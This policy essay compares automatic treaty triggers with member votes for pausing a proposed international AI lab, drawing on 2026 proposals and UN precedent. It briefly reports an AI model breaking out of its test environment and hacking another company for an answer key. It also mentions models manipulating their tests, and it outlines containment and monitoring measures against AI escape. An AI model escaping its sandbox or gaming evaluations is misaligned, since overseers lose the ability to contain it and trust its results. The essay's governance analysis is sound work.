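# Automatic pause triggers or member votes: how a joint AI lab should decide to stop

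## What a pause clause in a joint lab's treaty would decide

A joint AI lab would be an international organisation in which several states develop advanced AI together under shared oversight, instead of leaving the work to rival companies and national programmes. No such lab exists, but proposals for one include a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments once jointly ran communications satellites.

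A joint AI lab would need a way to stop if its models turned out to be good at breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, or if its staff came to doubt that they could control what they were training. The founding states could write into the treaty that the lab must pause when a measured quantity reaches a stated level, or they could leave the members to vote on a pause when the occasion arises. In practice the two approaches overlap, and a few words of treaty text can move a lab from one to the other.

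### What the charter can fix

The lab's founding treaty, or charter, takes precedence over the everyday decisions of its council of member states. The council can reverse its own votes, such as those on next year's budget or which model to train next, but the charter changes only by amendment. For most treaties, this means that the member governments agree on a new text and then ratify it at home, often through their parliaments, which can easily take years. So if the charter contains a pause rule, a council majority that objects when the rule takes effect can't remove it by a vote. The charter binds the council more tightly than it binds the member states, because a government can still withdraw from the treaty or ignore it.

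A charter can also fix what happens when the members disagree. Suppose a lab has ten members and its council needs a two-thirds majority, or seven votes, for any decision. If the charter contains no pause rule, work continues until seven members vote to stop it, so four can keep it going. If the charter instead imposes a pause at a certain threshold and lets the council lift it by the same majority (an override), work stays stopped until seven members vote to resume, so four can keep it stopped. The pause rule therefore changes which side needs seven votes, even when the members, the required majority and the evidence are the same.

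### Training, internal use and release

A pause stops certain work until a stated condition is met, and the treaty has to specify which work. It could be a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities; internal use, in which the lab's own staff use a model to write code or do research; or release to governments, companies or the public.

Stopping a model's release protects outsiders from its misuse, but the lab can still use the model to build a stronger one. This gap has become more important. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. He gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures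 Project's *AI 2040* (a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI by treaty), assigns different kinds of work to different data centres. Those that serve customers may run only approved models. Training and experiments happen in other, more closely monitored data centres, and any AI that does AI research must also run there, in the highest of three risk tiers. A pause clause that covered training and release but not internal use would not stop the work in that tier.

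### What a clause can measure

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially in dangerous areas. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking exercises in a sealed-off network, let it work alone and count how many it completes. The score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw the ability out. Testers also need a model to test, so an evaluation cannot give warning before training has begun. Models can also interfere with the test. According to the summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment earlier this year through previously unknown software flaws and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for an answer key.

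Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation for training on text is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lab can work this out before a run starts, which is the great attraction of compute as a trigger. But compute is a measure of effort, and two models that took the same effort can differ a good deal in what they can do.

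A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The blogger Scott Alexander outlines one in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario. Its main claim is that AIs at the level of the best human experts could not escape their data centres even if they tried. This rests on four smaller claims: the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do, and hired attackers keep testing the defences. An assessor can check each claim separately. Alexander adds that the argument would fail for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so approval of a safety case for one model does not carry over to a much stronger successor.

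### The six parts of a pause clause

With these tools a drafter could write something like the following (the clause is invented):

> When the Evaluation Board finds that a model in training completes at least half of the hacking tasks in Annex B without human help, the laboratory shall stop training that model for at least ninety days, and shall resume only after the Board has approved a safety case for it.

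The clause has six parts, and a drafter can word any of them to let members decide case by case.

| Part | In the invented clause | Wording that would restore discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of Annex B tasks the model completes unaided | "the model's overall danger to the public" |
| Threshold | One half | "an unacceptable share" |
| Certifier | The Evaluation Board | "the council" |
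| Consequence | Training of that model stops | "the council shall consider a stop" |
| Duration | At least ninety days | "as long as the council thinks fit" |
| Restart condition | The Board approves a safety case | "when the council judges it safe to resume" |

The change to the consequence is the easiest to spot, since it replaces a pause with a meeting. Changing the certifier weakens the rule nearly as much, because members who want to continue can then vote that the model has not reached one half. This change looks more harmless because the text keeps the number and the word "shall".

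Vague thresholds have the same effect, and they are common because people can agree on them. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for linking pauses to capability evaluations, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The respondents could agree because each could decide what "sufficiently" meant, but ten governments negotiating a charter would have to agree on a numerical threshold.

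Restart conditions are just as easy to leave open. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported on an open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. If a treaty clause used that wording, someone would have to decide when the condition had been met. If the charter didn't name anyone, the members would presumably have to decide themselves, and a pause that began automatically would end by vote.

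Even the most tightly worded clause requires some judgement. Somebody has to choose the tasks in Annex B, and the Board has to decide whether a hint from a tester counts as human help. An automatic trigger is a charter clause under which a certified threshold crossing starts a pause without a vote. It moves those judgements away from the council, and it means the annex tasks are chosen before anyone knows which model they will affect.

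### Where matters stand in December 2026

This year's debate has been about slowing AI by agreement among separate developers and states, and the pauses that have happened were discretionary. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in remarks that appear in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Anthropic also decided on its own to delay a training run. None of the main proposals of 2026 would create a joint lab, and they differ in how close they come to an automatic trigger.

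The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is the furthest from having an automatic pause trigger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and behavior, a company team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Companies are supposed to fix the problems these layers reveal, but none of the four requires a pause in response to a measured result. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

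On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek an agreement between states on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails it would rest on: AI that people can direct and correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Under the guardrail on control, people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong "and step in", but there is no threshold at which they must. One could yet appear in the new international standards, details of which Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. China has plans for its own institution, and Semafor noted this summer that the country's top diplomat had spoken of speeding up the creation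 of a global AI cooperation organisation.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked Washington to support joint work among countries on the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They argued that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist. The letter contains no trigger. The signatories did not even ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). A pause clause would be one of the tools they want built.

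Amodei's plan of September has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The step for democracies includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Unlike a pause at a threshold, a limit on rate would let a developer pass any level of capability without stopping, as long as it kept to the permitted speed. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and none of the three steps sets a level of capability at which work must stop.

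Amodei had proposed something closer to a trigger in June. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes his scheme, which requires third-party testing of any model above a set amount of training compute. If independent assessors judge the model's risks unacceptable in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, the government may block or reverse its release. Passing the compute threshold automatically triggers only the testing, and the government then decides whether to act on the results.

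"AI 2040: Plan A" comes closest. The AI Futures Project published it in July as a recommendation, not a forecast, and puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%. The scenario includes about six months in 2029 with no large-scale AI research. Later, in Alexander's account, existing companies train new models in monitored data centres under a "moving capabilities ceiling", which the United States and China raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend.

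A ceiling of this sort is a threshold with a consequence attached, but the two governments choose its level. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* leaves them to negotiate a "capabilities schedule" that sets out which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth accepting. Plan A does not create a single global regulator, so each country polices its own companies while the others verify. The ceiling resembles an automatic trigger when talks fail. If Washington and Beijing cannot agree to raise it, it presumably stays where it is, and either government can hold the work back by withholding its consent.

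## The case for writing the pause into the charter

Supporters of an automatic trigger want a treaty to provide for stopping the work, so that it doesn't stop only when talks between governments break down. Most have written about pacts between rival states or between companies, and only some about a joint lab, so a few of their arguments need adapting.

### Agreeing on when to brake

"Do not negotiate how fast AI should move. Negotiate when to brake." The slogan comes from Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate against money laundering. The argument runs roughly as follows:

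- Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, and they won't agree soon on surveillance, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve.
- Neither gains if AI systems copy themselves beyond anyone's control, evade oversight or make a biological or cyber catastrophe possible.
- Therefore they can agree in advance on signs that such a capability is near, and on which work stops when the signs appear, without agreeing on much else.

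It may be too late to stop once a model can copy itself or escape control, so Wagman wants the agreement to rest on early warning indicators. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, cleverer attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sharp gain in dangerous biological or hacking ability, an unusual jump in computing use, and development practices that make it harder to see what the systems are doing. If the indicators show that the danger is growing faster than the safeguards, "specified development steps slow or pause before that capability is reached."

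This depends on governments sharing the same fears, and there is some evidence that they do. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for the risks of the most advanced AI, and that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. But governments can worry about the same dangers and still refuse to accept the same threshold. Wagman's indicators are also not yet thresholds. Negotiators would have to decide how fast "rapid" is, which could revive some of the dispute over speed that the slogan is meant to avoid.

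A joint lab would make part of a pause easier to verify. Wagman argues that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is also holding back, and that a pact should therefore make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Members with their own staff in a joint lab could see for themselves whether it had stopped, but not whether another member was running a secret project at home.

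### Setting the terms before anyone knows who will lose

The second argument is that members will agree on fairer terms if they settle them before they know how much a pause would hurt them. A pause will hurt some members more than others, since one may have industries waiting for the next model while another may have little use for it.

Suppose a pause would spare each of a lab's ten members a danger worth 5 units, but four of them would also lose 10 units each. When they sign the charter, nobody knows which four. Each member expects to gain 5 and lose 4 (a 40% chance of losing 10), so all ten have reason to sign. Two years later, the lab is close to the threshold and the four know who they are. A pause would now leave each of them 5 units worse off, so they vote against it. The other six are one short of the seven votes the council needs, and work continues, even though the pause would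 have brought the group a total benefit of 50 units against a total loss of 40. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best when its maker adopts it, but the maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to money. They propose that states promise to share income from AI, and do so before anyone has earned it, because governments are more likely to accept and honour such promises if they make them in advance. They also think that preparing measures early makes governments less likely to respond badly in a sudden crisis.

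The argument's weak point is that the founders would be uncertain about so little. A state that hosts the data centres or makes the chips already knows that it has more to lose from a pause than a state that does neither. It doesn't know which model will cross the threshold, when that will happen, or whose plans will depend on that model. This uncertainty shrinks as the threshold gets closer, so the argument mainly supports signing soon.

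Anthropic made a similar point about timing in June. In a post that Quartz (2026) quoted, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company wants developers to agree on a way to slow or pause development while AI still does only part of the work of improving itself. An option is weaker than an automatic trigger, though, because someone still has to choose to use it.

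### A vote may come too late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. By contrast, AI went in four years from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Suppose a training run needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the data centre sustains 10²⁰ operations a second (an assumed figure, but a plausible one for a very large site). The run takes 6 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week. If testers find something alarming on the third day, the council's ten delegations have four days to read the results, get instructions from their capitals and vote. If they take longer and the charter has no automatic trigger, the lab will finish training the model before the members decide whether to stop. The argument is that the stop must not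 wait for the vote, because a dangerous step can take less time than a vote and work continues until the vote succeeds.

The first premise would become more plausible if AI sped up its own development. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch a hypothetical curve on which AI goes far beyond human ability in less time than it took to reach it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) reject any scheme that tests only finished models, because a system might improve quickly during training. Their consortium would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with constant oversight and ways to "abort training if there are signs of dangerous capabilities".

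Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) accepts that governments may not act until something has gone wrong. It recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty texts, with red lines already in them, that states could adopt rapidly in a crisis. It also recommends domestic crisis powers with trigger conditions set in advance.

Speed matters when testers discover something in the middle of a training run, or when a model is already in use inside the lab. It matters less for a compute threshold, because the lab knows the size of a run before it starts and the council has time to vote. Even when speed matters, a trigger saves only the time the council would take, since the testers still need time to do their work. The need for speed is also only a reason to stop before a vote, so the charter could stop the work automatically and then have the members vote on what happens next.

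### What outsiders can expect

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes if-then commitments, which take this form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ..." If necessary, the developer delays training or release until the mitigations are in place. Anyone who reads such a commitment knows both the condition and the consequence.

The fourth argument is that a published rule is easier to predict than the votes of ten governments. Rival states, companies and the public decide what to do partly based on what they expect the lab to do, so a rule would make it easier for them to plan, and perhaps to hold back too.

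The lab's own staff could also plan for a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, advises developers to decide in advance what other work their computers would do during a pause, and to avoid promising release dates. If a failed test always stops work, developers also have a reason to invest in safety before the test. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that these benefits are only plausible, since nobody had tried the scheme.

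Predictability can also help rivals, who would know when to speed up their own work if the lab had to stop for ninety days. Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that Chinese companies would catch up during a pause by American companies was overblown. They argued that pauses would be too short to matter much, that American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build such models. Those were judgements about the race in 2023, and a joint lab could hardly count on them now. The MAGIC proposal addresses the problem more generally by banning large training runs everywhere else. Without such a ban, a joint lab would have to accept that competitors as well as allies could plan around its rule.

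### How close the proposals come to an automatic trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties on advanced AI. Most would begin regulation at a compute threshold, but the thresholds in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international lab may work, and a few add a third that nobody may cross. The review ends by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

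The table compares the proposals that come closest to an automatic trigger.

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides that the line is crossed | Where a vote could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagman's pact | "Specified development steps" | The pact relies on agreed indicators; evaluators inside companies could supply part of the evidence | The operative sentence puts no vote between indicators and pause |
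| Tolga Bilge's treaty, in the account of Scholefield and colleagues | Development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A count of operations; the review names no certifier | The review mentions no vote |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Development of any system that poses an "unacceptable risk" | A scientific commission assesses the risk | A council of states sets the thresholds and authorises the lab's work |
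| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Training that shows signs of danger, and all further building if safety is unproven | Not named | Not stated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | Development of a model that poses an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | No vote; states enforce the finding |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Training and release of the failed model and similar ones, and publication of related research | An outside auditor runs the tests in three of the four versions | In one version, developers decide together when to resume |

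Bilge's treaty is the most mechanical of these. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop all models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a training run would pass the lower line after about 17 minutes and reach the upper one in just under three days. The week-long run in the earlier example would be illegal. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the treaty sets no condition for lifting the upper limit, so the limit is a permanent ceiling.

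Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers of risk: negligible, manageable, tolerable and unacceptable. Licensed developers may build systems with manageable risk, but only the joint lab may build those with tolerable risk. Nobody may develop a system with unacceptable risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". If AI advanced faster than control methods, even the joint lab would hold back from training the most powerful models possible.

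The members' votes matter a good deal in this design. The council decides where the tiers begin, and it authorises the lab's work above the licensed limit on the recommendation of a separate agency. The lab therefore needs approval before it starts such work, which favours caution. But a council that wanted to build something in the prohibited fourth tier could try to move the boundary. Whether the prohibition would hold depends on how difficult the protocol makes such a change, and the proposal does not specify the majority required.

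MAGIC also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and then expand slowly. Without proof of safety, it would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs". Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge the proof.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives the decision to pause to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and test models above it during development. If they find an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused." Scholefield and colleagues explicitly refuse an exemption for an international lab, so a joint lab would face the same rule as any company. However, the wording is unclear about what happens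 if the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. One sentence requires them to be convinced that it does not, which implies a stop, while the next requires a pause if they determine that it does, which would let work go on. The treaty's provisions also have no rule for when two institutes disagree.

*Coordinated Pausing* concerns separate companies, but its four versions show how much can change while the trigger stays the same. In all of them a developer should pause "whenever, and each time, a model fails a set of evaluations". They differ mainly in what makes the developer comply and who may end the pause:

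- **Voluntary pausing:** public pressure is the only sanction, and each developer decides when to resume.
- **A pausing agreement:** developers sign a contract with penalties, and they decide on the restart together.
- **A mutual auditor:** developers all hire the same auditor, and they may resume only with its permission.
- **Pausing requirements:** the law requires the pause, and a regulator decides on the restart after hearing the auditor's recommendation.

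Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the most promising version at the time and wanted legal requirements eventually. A charter trigger would resemble those requirements but apply to the joint lab instead of a developer. The contract version already mixes the two approaches, since a failed test stops the work and the participants then decide on the restart among themselves, possibly by vote.

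### Missing certifiers and restart conditions

One objection is that most of these texts are vague about who certifies that a model has crossed a threshold, what ends a pause, or both. A threshold does little if nobody has the authority to make that finding. Someone also has to judge whether safety mechanisms are "adequate" and what counts as "new evidence and breakthroughs". The Next Web noted the same difficulty with Anthropic's appeal in June, writing that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it.

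Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC only as one possible future, and leave aside both its political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing the ban outside it. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of their scheme, but leave its level to later research. They say it should be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models get through. For the restart, they suggest harder and more varied tests than the ones the model failed. They doubt that tests can settle everything, and conclude that "the actor who makes this decision will likely need discretion."

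Supporters of a trigger concede a lot by accepting that the decision to restart requires judgement. A charter can't replace that judgement and can only specify whose judgement counts, though that could be an auditor's or a regulator's rather than the members'.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical one of how much risk a system poses. To decide what risk is acceptable, politicians could look to other industries, such as nuclear power, where the chance of severe core damage must usually be below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists would estimate the system's risk, and while they disagreed, regulators would be guided by the most conservative estimates in a reasonable range. Developers who wanted to proceed would then have a reason to improve the science.

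This lets a certifier act before the science has matured, but it could also keep the lab shut for a very long time. If reasonable estimates of a model's risk run from one in a million to one in ten, the certifier would have to use one in ten. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open how the assurance needed to continue work would be measured, "and by whom", and whether anyone can obtain it for an unprecedented technology.

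Scholefield and colleagues would let their institutes change the threshold and add other measures as research improves. Meanwhile, governments would start with steps that need no new science, such as security audits and reports from cloud companies on their customers' computing use. That makes sense for starting a treaty, but it leaves open how a restart would work.

At least one draft treaty is more definite about who decides. *Article IV*, its clause on AI training, lets a halted training run resume only with approval from an international agency, the ISIA, and allows certain exceptions by a two-thirds vote of an executive council.

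The case for a trigger would be weaker if the charter didn't also include terms for restarting. The lab would still stop quickly if the charter named someone to certify that the trigger had been met. But the members would then negotiate the restart knowing exactly whom the pause was hurting, and outsiders could not predict when work would resume, even if they could predict when it would stop.

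## The case for leaving the pause to the members' votes

Supporters of an automatic trigger accept that restarting the work takes judgement. Those who prefer a vote think stopping it does too. They see a crossed threshold as one piece of evidence, which the members should weigh against everything else they know at the time.

### What a threshold leaves out

The founders would have to choose a threshold years before anyone built a model that crossed it, and they could get it wrong. A model might be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test, or it might cross the threshold when that no longer mattered. For example, a model could complete half of a charter's hacking tasks after an earlier model had helped companies fix the flaws those tasks exploit.

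Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on Anthropic's safety policy, is among the critics of binding commitments by AI companies, but an older version of this argument concerns war. In 1952, when the United Nations was trying to define aggression, Britain objected in a letter reproduced in *The Search for World Peace*. Britain argued that no country's criminal law lists the acts that amount to murder, because the same act can be murder, excusable or even justified, depending on the circumstances.

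A charter doesn't have to list every danger, though. Yugoslavia proposed in the same year that the UN should list the traditional forms of aggression and stay free to condemn others. A lab could likewise have triggers for the dangers its founders foresaw and vote on the rest. To rule that out, advocates of discretion must also argue that once a list exists, people stop worrying about what isn't on it. That seems plausible for a lab. If a model has passed every test in the annex, a manager who wants to continue can easily answer a colleague's other worries by pointing to the results.

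### Spending the lead on a false alarm

Whether to pause also depends on how close the lab's rivals are, and no test of the lab's own model can measure that. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty for a joint lab, the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would have the lab fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down when it matters most.

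MacAskill also thinks a pause is worth more later, because far more labour will be available for safety work once AI systems can do research. This reason appears in a note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*.

Suppose the lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. A month of paused work produces one unit of safety research today, but will produce ten once AI researchers can help. A three-month pause now produces 3 units and leaves three months of lead, which can produce 30 more later. Saving all six months for later would produce 60. If the alarm that triggered the pause is false, the lab ends up with 27 fewer units of safety research than if it had waited.

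Ignoring a real alarm could cost much more. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, D the damage from ignoring a real one, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is the better bet when

p × D > (1 − p) × C

The members can learn something about p from a capability test, and the founders can estimate D when they choose what to test. But C depends on what rivals are doing at the time. If all the rivals have stopped too, C is close to zero.

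The rivals' position matters less as the danger grows. With C at 27 and D at 50, the lab should pause only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 35%, so knowing where the rivals are helps a great deal. With D at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2.6%, and the members should pause on quite weak evidence wherever the rivals are. The argument from the lead is therefore much stronger against triggers for moderate dangers, or triggers based on tests that often give false alarms, than against a trigger for catastrophe.

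### Who answers for the decision

A member could lose an industry or a military advantage if the lab pauses, and people could die if it continues. Advocates of a vote argue that people who can lose office should make that choice, since voters can remove a minister but not an evaluation board.

The great powers took a similar position in 1945, when fifty countries met in San Francisco to write the UN Charter. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, which sponsored the conference, argued in a joint statement on Security Council voting that the Council's permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred." The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 reprints the statement.

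Smaller states wanted protection too. Canada proposed that any country whose troops the Council wanted to use should have a say in the decision. The Dutch delegate summed up the principle as "no military action without representation", and it became Article 44 of the Charter. According to the conference records of the United Nations (1945), the Dutch delegate warned that the amendment would help determine whether his government accepted the Charter as a whole.

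A joint lab could have the same problem with ratification, because a state may refuse to sign a treaty that can stop a project it has paid for. If the lab needs that state, a strict trigger in the charter might prevent the lab from being created at all, and development would continue under national programmes and companies that have no duty to pause. MacAskill's draft gives the United States more than half the votes largely because he assumes that the project needs the United States and that the country would not accept less influence.

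The argument is weaker for everyone else. A member with 2% of the votes gives up little when an automatic trigger replaces a vote it would probably lose, and it might refuse to ratify a treaty that has no trigger. A trigger also leaves some accountability, because the governments and parliaments that approve the treaty answer for its contents. But they may have left office by the time the trigger causes a pause, and their successors would have to defend a decision they didn't make.

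### How MacAskill's lab would decide to pause

Forethought's draft treaty would create an "Intelsat for AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The lab would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. MacAskill offers these specifics to make the idea concrete, and calls them "almost certainly off-base".

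Countries' voting power is based on their equity. The United States has 52%, and the other eight founders have 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack the lab's members or train very large models without its permission. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, but those on a list of major decisions need two thirds. The list includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how to enforce the lab's agreements and whether to amend the treaty. Pausing is not on the list. The table shows who could decide what if every share carried a vote.

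| Decision | Votes needed | United States alone (52%) | Everyone else together (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or resume training | More than half | Decides either way | Can neither decide nor block |
| Deploy a model | Two thirds | Can block | Can block |
| Adopt the responsible scaling policy | Two thirds | Can block | Can block |
| Enforce agreements or amend the treaty | Two thirds | Can block | Can block |

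If testers found something alarming during a training run, the lab would first consult its responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safeguards. The members adopt this policy by a two-thirds vote, and they could write an automatic pause into it. The nine founders have 67% of the votes, just enough to adopt it if they all agree. But enforcement also needs a two-thirds vote. If that requirement covers the scaling policy, the United States could vote for a pause rule and later block its enforcement.

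If the policy leaves the decision open, or the members have failed to agree on a policy, they hold an ordinary vote on whether to pause. The United States could then stop or continue the run against the wishes of every other member.

The other members have more power once training ends. Deployment needs two thirds of the votes, so members with just over a third can block it. The eight smaller founders don't have enough and would need another 18 or 19 percentage points from other countries. "Deploy" may not cover internal use, so the lab might still be free to use a blocked model to build its successor.

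Even these protections depend on how the lab counts shares. If only shares held by countries carry votes, then before anyone buys the 23%, the United States has 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The draft leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. If it doesn't, the US share is even higher. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits this safeguard.

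The draft does have a certifier of a sort, an expert committee that decides, if necessary, when the lab has reached AGI. The treaty is interim, and the members must replace it with a permanent one within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This fits MacAskill's wish to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The committee's finding can therefore set a deadline for negotiations, but the lab is free to keep building during the talks.

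A member that lost the vote on a pause would have few ways to stop the work. Outside the treaty text, the plan gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill wants these in case the United States seizes the data centres after AGI arrives, though he suspects that the United States would reject the idea. A leader who used one to reverse a lost vote would presumably be breaking the agreement. In a milder variant in Forethought's newsletter version, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the terms.

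The plan would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. It hides a key as the constant term s of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore s, but five reveal nothing about s. Four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked by withholding their points. They probably couldn't interrupt a training run this way, because the computers need to read the weights while updating them.

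One government therefore has almost all the discretion over training in this lab. But the design does avoid deadlock. MacAskill lists less exposure to "stalemate in the Security Council" among the advantages of a coalition lab over a UN-led one.

### Why the UN rejected automatic action

The Security Council is a useful precedent because the states that created it considered an automatic rule and turned it down. On 18 May 1945 Bolivia's delegate in San Francisco moved that the Council intervene immediately whenever any of seven listed events occurred. The events ranged from invasion and declarations of war to support for armed bands and refusal to obey an international court. The Council would have remained free to act in other cases.

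Supporters of automatic action included Mexico, Egypt, Ethiopia and New Zealand. According to United Nations minutes, they argued that states should know in advance which acts would bring sanctions, and that nobody could doubt the need to act after an invasion. They also worried about the veto, since action needed seven of the Council's eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If a single vote could prevent action, they argued, the Charter had to list cases in which action was automatic.

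The opponents included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France, along with smaller states such as Norway and Chile. They argued that:

- Nobody could list every act of aggression, and the Council would tend to overlook those that were missing.
- Aggression was hard to define in advance but easy to recognise once it had happened.
- Even an invasion could be misleading, because the other side might have provoked it.
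- Automatic action could force the Council to apply sanctions too early.

On 21 May the committee rejected the motion by 22 votes to 12. Its report, quoted in *The Search for World Peace*, said that modern warfare was changing too fast for a full definition and that an aggressor could exploit whatever the list left out. The committee left the Council "the entire decision" on what counted as aggression or a threat to peace, a role that Article 39 of the Charter gives it.

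Bolivia warned that the lack of specified cases would make the system slower and less effective. Critics can cite later events in support. By 1950, according to Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression*, the Council had largely failed in its Article 39 role. That year Yugoslavia proposed what a United Nations record calls "an automatic method of detecting the aggressor". A 2026 opinion piece in The National noted that the Council never agreed that the war in Syria met the Article 39 threshold, and argued that states now act by themselves, or through proxies, when they expect the Council to be paralysed. Đipalo, in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, goes further and argues that Article 39 imposes a duty which the Council breached by failing to act on Iraq in 2014.

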